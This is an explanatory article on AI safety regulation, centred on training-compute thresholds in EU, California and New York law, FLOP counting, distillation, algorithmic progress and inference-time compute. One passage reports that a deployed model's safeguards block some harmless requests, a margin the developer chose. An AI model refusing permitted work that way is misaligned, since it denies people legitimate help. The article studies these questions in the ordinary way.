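# Compute, data and deployment settings as limits on AI safety regulation

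## How AI systems are built and run, and where safety rules apply

AI safety regulation consists of the laws and official orders that governments use to try to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. It covers systems as different as general-purpose chatbots, programs that rank job applicants, software that reads medical scans, and self-driving cars. All of them depend on three resources: computing power ("compute"), data for training and testing, and a setting to run in, which includes the users, the equipment and any human supervision. People disagree about whether a safety rule can succeed if it ignores these resources. Lawmakers have some reason to care about the answer, since US state legislators alone introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a guide for lawyers and policymakers.

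### From raw text to daily use

A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Most companies keep the details of training private, so an open system is the easiest to follow from the beginning. One example is Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) described each stage in *Olmo 3* and published the data, the code and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. The larger of the two model sizes has 32 billion parameters.

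The team first assembled a pool of 9 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) from web pages, academic papers and other sources. It then removed duplicates and drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from the pool, using the better material more than once. Developers can also remove harmful or private material at this stage, which is called data filtering.

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, came next. The model predicts the next token in a text, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this took 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips, which are made for AI work, and then 35 days on 1,024 of them. The usual unit for such work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Total FLOP measure how much computing a task used,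 whatever the speed of the chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares this to the distance a car has covered, as distinct from its speed. Training compute is the total used to produce a model before anyone uses it, but developers and lawmakers have no agreed way of counting it.

Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned many patterns but has had little training in how to be useful. Olmo 3 then went through midtraining, a term without a standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between the first stage and the last, typically with less data than pretraining and more specialised data. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and general knowledge. Another short stage then taught the model to handle long documents.

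Post-training came last and took about nine days. The team first trained the model on sample answers, many of them with the reasoning written out. It then used pairs of better and worse answers to push the model toward the better kind. Finally, it applied reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem and a score rewards good attempts. In mathematics, for example, a program can check the answer. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the whole Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 5.93 trillion used in pretraining. Yet post-training turned one base model into both Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers at once.

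The Think model took 56 days from the start of training to the last tests. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $2.75 million, which covers one run of a recipe the team had already worked out but not the research behind it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts.

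Testing goes on throughout, but the tests that matter most to regulators come just before release. Olmo 3's published scores mostly measure abilities such as mathematics, coding and reasoning. A model nearer the frontier undergoes more kinds of tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September, reports tests for deception and for help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking and harmful requests, among many others. Anthropic ran most of them itself and brought in outside testers for some.

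Developers release models in two ways. The Allen Institute published the weights of Olmo 3, making it an open-weight model, so anyone with enough hardware can run it and change it, and no one can recall it. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models and sells access to the models instead. Either way, each use of a model consumes inference compute, the FLOP needed to run it on a task. One request needs far less compute than training did, but a popular model serves hundreds of millions of people, and its total inference compute can exceed its training compute many times over. Development also continues after release. Developers collect complaints, retrain the model on new examples and connect it to new sources of information, so the product in use a year later may differ a good deal from the one that passed the tests.

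### Models, systems and the risk they pose

People rarely use a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access, links to other applications and software that screens inputs and outputs. A model's scaffold is the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. The deployment environment surrounds the whole system and includes the users, the inputs, the permissions, the hardware and the people who monitor the system.

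Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards and access rules. Fable is open to the general public and has safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of those safeguards in Mythos and gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company kept this arrangement for the next version.

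The pair also illustrates the difference between capability, hazard and risk, which debates about AI often confuse. A capability is something a system can do, a hazard is the harm that could result, and risk combines how likely that harm is with how bad it would be. Risk can be assessed only for a specific setting. Anthropic judged that the model behind both products could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. That capability is in the weights, so both products share it, along with the hazard of a weapon in the wrong hands. The risk differs because Fable's depends on how well its safeguards hold against a determined stranger, while Mythos's depends on how carefully Anthropic chooses who gets access.

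The same distinctions apply to simpler software. A program that sorts job applications has a modest capability, and the hazard is that it turns away qualified people. The risk is small if a recruiter reads every application anyway. But the same program, with the same error rate, can keep thousands of people out of work if a large employer rejects everyone below a cut-off and no one reviews the rejections.

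### Three things called constraints

When a developer says that a constraint makes a safety measure impossible, the constraint may be a physical or mathematical limit, a limit of current budgets or methods, or a choice made for profit or convenience.

A hiring system cannot mathematically satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 definitions of a fair decision system, and that many of them exclude one another. In an invented example, two groups each have 100 applicants, with 50 good candidates in the first group and 20 in the second. A screening program picks 80% of the good candidates in each group, and 80% of the people it picks in each group are good. The program treats the groups alike on both measures, but it picks 10 unsuitable applicants from the first group and 4 from the second. An unsuitable applicant therefore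 has a 20% chance of being picked in the first group (10 out of 50) and a 5% chance in the second (4 out of 80).

Better engineering will not remove the gap. Write *p* for the share of good candidates in a group, *h* for the share of them that the program finds, and *v* for the share of its picks that are good. The chance that an unsuitable applicant gets through is then

*h* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

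If *h* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* is not, the result must differ unless the program picks no unsuitable people or no suitable ones. More computing power and data could bring the program closer to picking no unsuitable people, but the three kinds of equality cannot all hold while it still picks some of each.

Limits that come from budgets or methods are less fixed. To save compute, Ettinger and colleagues made many of their design decisions by testing small models. Because small models can do no better than chance on some important tasks, the team had to devise special measures to get a usable signal. A laboratory with more money could have run more of its experiments at full size. Methods also improve. The same team made its reinforcement learning four times as fast as before, and work that is too expensive for anyone this year may be routine in two years.

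Some limits result from companies' choices. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. The technology does not require this secrecy, since the Olmo team published all of these details for its own models. Protecting trade secrets may be a good commercial reason to withhold them, but a company could reverse that decision at any time.

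Many real cases combine a technical limit with a choice. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 block some harmless requests, partly because present methods cannot tell harmless requests from dangerous ones without error. The developer also chooses how much harmless work to give up for safety, and Anthropic says it chose a wider margin because the new model was better at hacking.

### Where a rule can apply

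A government that wants to reduce the risk from AI can step in at several points between the chip factory and the eventual harm:

1. At chips and data centres. Since late 2022 the US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, with several changes of mind along the way.
2. At the training run. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which it presumes that a model needs extra scrutiny. Rules on data belong here too: Illinois demands a person's consent before a company collects biometric data such as face scans, and this narrows what a developer can use to train facial recognition.
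3. At the model's release. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page about the two models. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, also mentions the withdrawal.
4. At the firm that deploys the system. California has anti-discrimination regulations for automated employment systems, which an employer must heed when it lets software sort applicants.
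5. At the particular use. Several US cities forbid their police to use facial recognition, whatever model lies underneath.

One company may operate at several of these points. Google rents out computing power, holds vast amounts of data through YouTube, trains models and sells products built on them, so a rule may apply to it in one role but not in another.

Curl and Rozenshtein observe that rules become less targeted the further they are from the eventual use. An export ban on chips holds back medical research as much as weapons research because both use the same chips. A rule for hospitals or employers can target the harm itself, but enforcing it means monitoring a large number of organisations. Chips are easier to monitor because a handful of firms design and make the advanced ones, a government can count them, and large data centres are hard to hide.

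### The claim in four steps

From facts of this sort one can build an argument with a strong conclusion about AI law:

1. The risk from an AI system depends on the compute spent on it, the data used to train and test it, and the setting in which it runs.
2. A safety rule works only if its target tracks that risk, if the people it binds can comply with it, and if someone can check whether they have complied.
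3. A rule written without regard to compute, data and deployment fails at least one of these tests.
4. Such rules therefore cannot be enforced.

A rule's target is what it measures, requires or forbids, such as an amount of training compute, a test before release or use by the police. The target tracks risk if the systems the rule covers are generally more dangerous than those it doesn't. A rule is enforceable if people can comply with it and an authority can detect a breach and establish who committed it. Curl and Rozenshtein would also ask whether an agency has the powers, expertise and money to enforce the rule, and whether the penalties are enough to deter breaches, but the four steps leave both questions aside.

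A statute that ordered employers to use only hiring software that is fair by every recognised definition would be an example of the rules covered by the third step. It would target a real harm, and an inspector with enough of an employer's records could measure each kind of fairness. But where the groups differ as they did in the example above, no employer could obey the statute with software that makes mistakes. According to the third step, every rule written with the same disregard for compute, data and deployment fails at least one test, though not always the same one.

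## Training compute as a measure of capability and a legal trigger

The European Union, California and New York already impose extra duties on developers whose models exceed a training compute threshold. A developer can calculate a FLOP count and an inspector can check it, but it is much less certain that the count tracks risk. Using training compute as a proxy for risk assumes that more compute makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model is more dangerous.

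### Why more compute has meant better models

A model's loss is a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Across many models, loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises, a pattern known as a scaling law. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write the part of the loss that training can remove as

*L* = *A* × *C*^(−α),

where *C* is training compute and *A* and α are constants fitted to data, with α between 0 and 1. In practice α is small, so progress is expensive. On a widely used estimate, a developer needs about 90 times as much compute to halve the error. But the return is predictable, and companies have kept paying for it. Between 2018 and 2024 the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold every year, as Erben, Negele and colleagues report in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint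 Research Centre.

Regulators worry about what a model can do, not its loss, and the evidence linking compute to capabilities is weaker than the evidence linking it to loss. Erben and colleagues cite work in which compute weakly predicts average scores over many tests, but they warn that it does not reliably predict performance on any one task. A regulator who knows only the FLOP count can guess that a model is strong in general, but not whether it is good at designing toxins.

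### Counting the operations

There are two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) occur when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the algorithm works out how to adjust the weights. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. For models that use only part of their network for each token, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters.

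The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. It is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for the result of an earlier calculation. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster performs 6.6 × 10^18 operations a second and passes 10^25 operations in about 18 days. At the same utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size Elon Musk's company xAI reached in 2024, would pass 10^25 in three days and 10^26 in 29.

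The two estimates can be checked against each other. Olmo 3's larger model has 32 billion parameters and learned from about 6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives roughly 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training used 512 chips for 9.5 days and 1,024 chips for 35 days, a total of 3.5 billion chip-seconds, which would yield 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP at peak speed. The estimates agree if utilisation was about a third, which is ordinary. If a developer's numbers implied utilisation of 5% or 95%, an inspector would have good reason to question them. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators demand both estimates so they can make this comparison. Regulators would find it harder to detect a training run that nobody declared.

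Deciding what to count as training compute is harder than adding it up. Heim and Koessler (2024) would count only pretraining. They argue that scaling laws describe pretraining and that later fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%. A recital of the EU AI Act (part of its explanatory preamble) also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model. Erben and colleagues would count any computation that directly changes the released model's parameters. They would exclude abandoned experiments and the generation of reusable synthetic data, although they admit that the recital suggests including the latter.

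Disagreements over how to count training compute matter less than they might seem, because a 20% difference equals less than two months of growth when the largest runs grow fourfold a year. But for a model close to the legal threshold, the counting method can determine whether the law applies.

### The thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first national threshold in October 2023. It required companies to notify the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, describe how they protected the weights and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million.

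The EU AI Act sets the lowest compute threshold now in use. If a general-purpose model's training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has exceeded or will exceed the threshold. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

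California's SB 53, which is also in force, uses both compute and revenue thresholds. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must report critical safety incidents. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that these companies must publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how they would reduce that risk and how they protect unreleased weights.

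New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, has the same two tests. The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), expressly includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an earlier model in the compute total. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses, and must report critical incidents within 72 hours. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state a separate summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds, such as an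 attack with a biological weapon. BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to both BillTrack50 and the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Counting the models above each threshold is hard because most leading developers do not publish their training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that about 20 known models exceeded 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and none exceeded 10^26. The first known model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80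 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

The EU's threshold dates from 2023, and pressure to raise it has been growing. Erben and colleagues advised raising it to 10^26 because the current figure covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In 2025 the regulatory news service MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update. Bertuzzi (2026), an MLex reporter, wrote that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months.

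### Why regulators chose compute

The main argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can estimate a model's compute before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. This helps a regulator decide which models to examine before release, when it has little other information. Heim and Koessler grant that tests of a model's abilities would be a better guide to risk than its compute, and that the number of users would show how far a failure might spread. But a developer can test abilities only once a model exists, and can count users only after release. Erben and colleagues think a developer normally knows at least a week before the main training run begins that a model will exceed the threshold.

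Training also costs more as compute rises, so a compute threshold exempts small firms without naming them. At the $2 per chip-hour used above for Olmo 3, and with 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s costs about $14 million and a run of 10^26 about $140 million, so no university department will cross the higher threshold by accident. A cloud provider can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code, so a declaration can be checked without exposing trade secrets.

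Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade. For a given design and training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold gets a weaker and normally less risky model. They regard methods that achieve the same result with less compute as gradual progress, not evasion. This is the weakest part of their argument, because a regulator faces the same problem whether a capable model fell below the threshold by design or through ordinary progress.

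### Where the link to capability weakens

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) is the best-known case against thresholds. Hooker wrote it while leading the research lab of Cohere, an AI developer. She points out that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other number. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so the choice would have been hard to justify. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but these harms already appear in models much smaller than any threshold covers.

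Hooker also gives examples of small models beating larger ones. On a public leaderboard, Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are based on parameters, while the law uses FLOP. By the formula above, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens uses as much compute as training a 176-billion-parameter model on about 680 billion. The smaller models may therefore have won partly because they were trained on more text. Hooker's broader point still holds, since cleaner data and better training methods do save compute.

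More direct evidence comes from reasoning training, the kind of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. When the EU drafted its threshold, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, according to a 2025 essay by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI. They compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model probably built on it with reasoning training that used less than a tenth as much compute as the original pretraining. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, and the score on the hardest level of a mathematics test rose from 50% to 95%. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer on each question, but they judge that using the same compute for more pretraining would have changed almost nothing, even though it would have added the same amount to the model's FLOP total.

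Post-training can take even less compute. Erben and colleagues describe a case where developers trained a version of Llama 3.1 405B on pairs of better and worse answers. This took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one part in 80,000 of the original training, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. They call that improvement marginal and would normally exempt such small additions from detailed record-keeping. But they would let the regulator demand the records anyway, because such methods can greatly strengthen particular abilities, possibly including dangerous ones.

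By 2025, one developer's newer models no longer always used more training compute than its older ones. *AI software progress*, a page that collects Epoch AI's research, lists an analysis concluding that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The analysts thought GPT-6 would probably need more compute again.

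Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can produce a capable model with little training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and needed 3% of the teacher's training compute. Laboratories now use the method routinely because smaller models are cheaper to run. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related ways of reusing a model can reduce the compute a developer needs by up to about ten times. They propose that the law multiply the compute count to offset this saving. A distilled model that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train could then count as 2 × 10^25 and exceed the EU threshold.

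One could instead add the teacher's training compute to the student's. Erben and colleagues rejected this because no one knows how much of a teacher's ability passes into the text it writes, and an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote a given dataset. Their method would count only the computation the teacher performs specifically for the student's training. When one company owns both models, this omission may do little harm, because a teacher above the compute threshold is already under scrutiny. The omission is more serious when another firm trains a student on the teacher's outputs and publishes the student's weights.

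Counts of training compute often omit two further uses. Microsoft's phi-4 learned largely from synthetic text, and generating that text with GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pretraining. Developers also train separate reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The Google DeepMind and Epoch AI essay notes that OpenAI's researchers partly credited a strong reward model for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, yet no regulator counts the compute that went into the reward model.

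Legislators can close some of these gaps. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer who trains a model to just below the compute threshold and then fine-tunes it heavily. The US order did not clearly count that fine-tuning toward the threshold, but New York's statute does. Each such fix has to name a technique, however, and developers keep inventing new ones.

### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

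Even a perfect count of training compute would become a less reliable measure of capability over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules. Estimates of how fast this is happening differ greatly.

The standard estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, is that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, covers models released from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of capability, it takes the models that reached that level with less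 compute than any before them and fits a line through their compute over time. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold fall each year, and an average weighted by the analyst's own judgement gives 60-fold. Both figures depend on outsiders' guesses about how much compute companies used, and the analyst's forecast for the following year was correspondingly uncertain, at about 20-fold with an 80% chance of lying between 2 and 200.

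If the requirement falls *g*-fold each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 after

log 10 / log *g* years.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, it takes about two years and one month to fall tenfold, which is the gap between California's threshold and the EU's. At 16-fold a year it takes ten months, and at 60-fold less than seven. At the two faster rates, developers could match a model that California's law would cover today in less than a year, using too little compute to reach even the EU's threshold.

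Some of this fall in compute has little to do with better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical post from February 2026, argues that, apart from the invention of the Transformer, the design nearly all language models use, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. It credits much of the remaining progress to better data and to distillation from ever stronger models. The post checks this against nanochat, a recent small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 at one six-hundredth of the cost. It attributes roughly 15-fold of the saving to cheaper hardware and better use of it, and 40-fold to better algorithms and data, which is only about 1.7-fold a year over seven years.

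The high and low estimates can both be right, because the first company to reach a capability has no existing model to distil it from. It has to rely on more compute and on slower improvements in method. Later developers can learn from its outputs and published ideas, so the compute they need falls much faster. If a law is meant to give the government early notice of new capabilities, the slower rate is the relevant one, and a high threshold may work for years. But a law meant to cover everyone who has a certain dangerous capability would have to lower its threshold almost continuously to keep up with the faster rate.

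Fogelson and colleagues report that open-weight models have matched expensive proprietary models after a lag that is "often less than a year". Suppose the lag is exactly a year and the leading model took 10^26 FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match it falls 16-fold in that year, the open-weight model needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP and stays below the EU threshold. If it falls only threefold, the model needs about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and crosses the threshold. Whether the threshold covers an open-weight model, which cannot be recalled after release, therefore depends on how quickly the compute requirement falls.

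Whether the gap will close completely depends on what one measures. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on a measure with a ceiling, such as a test marked out of 100%, developers on a fixed budget eventually catch up with those whose spending grows exponentially, because both approach the ceiling. On a measure without one, such as the length of the task a model can complete, the richer developer can stay ahead indefinitely. The distinction matters for safety rules because a person who wants to copy a known weapon needs only a model that is good enough. Once cheap models reach that level, a threshold on the most expensive ones does not stop that person. But an attacker trying to break into a network defended by the best available AI may need a frontier model, so watching the few companies that can afford one remains useful.

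A fixed threshold thus covers more and more models that are no longer remarkable as budgets grow, while better methods allow models with once-remarkable abilities to fall below it. Erben and colleagues see good reasons to lower the threshold, because methods improve, and to raise it, because a regulator can examine only a limited number of models and society may learn to cope with abilities that once seemed alarming. They suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of its compute.

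### From capability to risk

Even if a FLOP count showed exactly what a model could do, it would not show how much harm to expect. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a briefing for policymakers based on Hooker's essay, treats these as separate inferences and finds that inferring risk from capability is no more reliable than inferring capability from compute. It contrasts compute thresholds with the birth weight below which doctors give a baby extra care, a threshold supported by evidence that links weight directly to danger. With AI, the harm that results from a capability also depends on the contents of the training data, the safety training and where people use the system.

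Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, so no training compute threshold could separate them, although they pose different risks. A program that rejects qualified job applicants may take only a tiny fraction of 10^25 FLOP to train. Heim and Koessler accept these limits and say that most requirements in a full system of AI law should not depend on training compute.

The revenue test in the two state laws is even less related to danger. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 FLOP has lighter duties than a company with $600 million and an identical model. The test is meant to keep the burden on firms that can bear it. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation.

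Defenders of thresholds can fairly reply to most of this that they never meant the number to measure risk. Heim and Koessler call it an "initial filter" that selects models for a closer look, which then determines the precautions a developer must take. Erben and colleagues would set it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A threshold used this way can be wrong about many models without doing much damage. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this point about a duty to register large models with the government, where a false alarm at worst causes a company unnecessary paperwork. But for rules that would forbid a model's release, the paper calls for carefully weighing costs and benefits.

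By this standard the existing laws are mostly sensible, because above the compute threshold they mainly require information, testing and planning. Even the critics at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI agree that regulators could still use compute to identify models that deserve scrutiny, and they expect the most advanced abilities to keep appearing where spending is highest. But they worry that training compute may eventually become a poor guide even to which models are at the frontier.

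But treating the compute threshold as a first filter deals better with false alarms than with misses, because an evaluation can clear a harmless model above the threshold but nobody is obliged to examine a dangerous one below it. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds. California and New York define a frontier model by training compute alone. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes, but it can only advise the legislature. Until the legislature changes the definitions, a developer whose models all stay below 10^26 operations has no duties under SB 53, however capable those models are.

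## Compute spent when a model is used

A training threshold counts only the compute used to train a model, but users can get more out of the same model by using more compute on each task. For example, AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, could use the same trained weights to choose a move immediately or to search through thousands of continuations first. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) gives the program's estimated rating as 3,055 without search, which is professional level, and 5,185 with search, which is far above any human.

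### How a fixed model does better

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so

inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens.

A model can use more tokens by reasoning for longer, writing out its working, correcting mistakes and trying other approaches before it answers. An agent, a model whose scaffold lets it act over many steps, can also correct mistakes as it works, for example by running a program, reading the error message and fixing the fault. Another way to use more tokens is to make many separate attempts at the task and keep the best. Several copies of a model can also work together, dividing up the task or checking one another's answers.

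Testers usually set budgets in tokens, which are only a rough guide to compute. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) recorded 693 runs of an engineering agent and found that the computer had processed only 6% of the tokens counted. The rest were earlier text, for which it reused stored calculations.

A single task takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. If Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model processed 50 million tokens without reusing any earlier computation, it would need 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP, about one part in 375,000 of its training compute. A user can therefore use a thousand times as much compute on an important task and still use far less than the developer did to train the model.

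### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of succeeding at a task each time it tries. The chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Thirty-five attempts give slightly better than even odds, and 228 give 99%. A model that looks nearly useless in a single trial can therefore be quite dependable for someone who can run it many times.

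The formula holds only if attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, and a success rate measured over many tasks does not guarantee either condition. If a model has a 4% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the other half, its average is 2%, but 100 attempts at each task will solve only about 49% of them. If it always solves 2% of the tasks and never solves the rest, further attempts will not solve any more.

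The user must also be able to recognise a success. A hundred attempts at a difficult medical question might produce two right answers and 98 wrong ones. A person who can't tell them apart and picks at random has a 2% chance of being right, the same as with a single attempt. An imperfect checker helps, but if it accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, only 29% of the answers it accepts will be right. This is less of a problem in programming and hacking, because the user can see whether the program runs or the attack gains access.

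*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, measured how much it helps models to know whether an answer is correct. Models could submit answers repeatedly, and were told either whether each answer was correct or only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, repeated submission added 25.2 percentage points with the correctness signal and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. On three other tests, the signal made no statistically significant difference to eventual success.

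Even the gains without the signal somewhat overstate the benefit to users, because the study counted a run as solved if any of its answers was right, and a user would still have to find the right one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the tests. They fell most in medicine, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

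Failed attempts can also have consequences. A student can get a practice problem wrong a hundred times without harm, but a burglar who tries a hundred doors will probably attract the police. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and each failure has a 10% chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack, an attacker with unlimited attempts has only about a 17% chance of succeeding.

### What inference compute is worth in training compute

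Ord relies on a 2023 estimate by Epoch AI that increasing inference compute tenfold can improve performance as much as increasing pretraining compute three- to tenfold. The gains often level off after inference compute has grown a few hundred- or thousandfold. The estimate predates reasoning models, so the ratio may have changed.

If the rate held over a long range, it would undermine training thresholds. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute. This assumes that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 5.6 times as much training, near the middle of the estimated range. At the bottom of the range, the model would still perform like one trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well above the EU's threshold but below California's. At the top, it would match a model trained with 10^28.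 The gains may level off before inference compute increases 10,000-fold. Ord points out that OpenAI's o3 could already use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

He does not conclude that legislators should abandon training thresholds. Models with large training budgets also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. One of his suggestions is a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference compute, though he admits that this would complicate a rule whose main attraction is its simplicity. Alternatively, regulators could rely more on tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models already requires developers to take inference compute into account when they assess risk.

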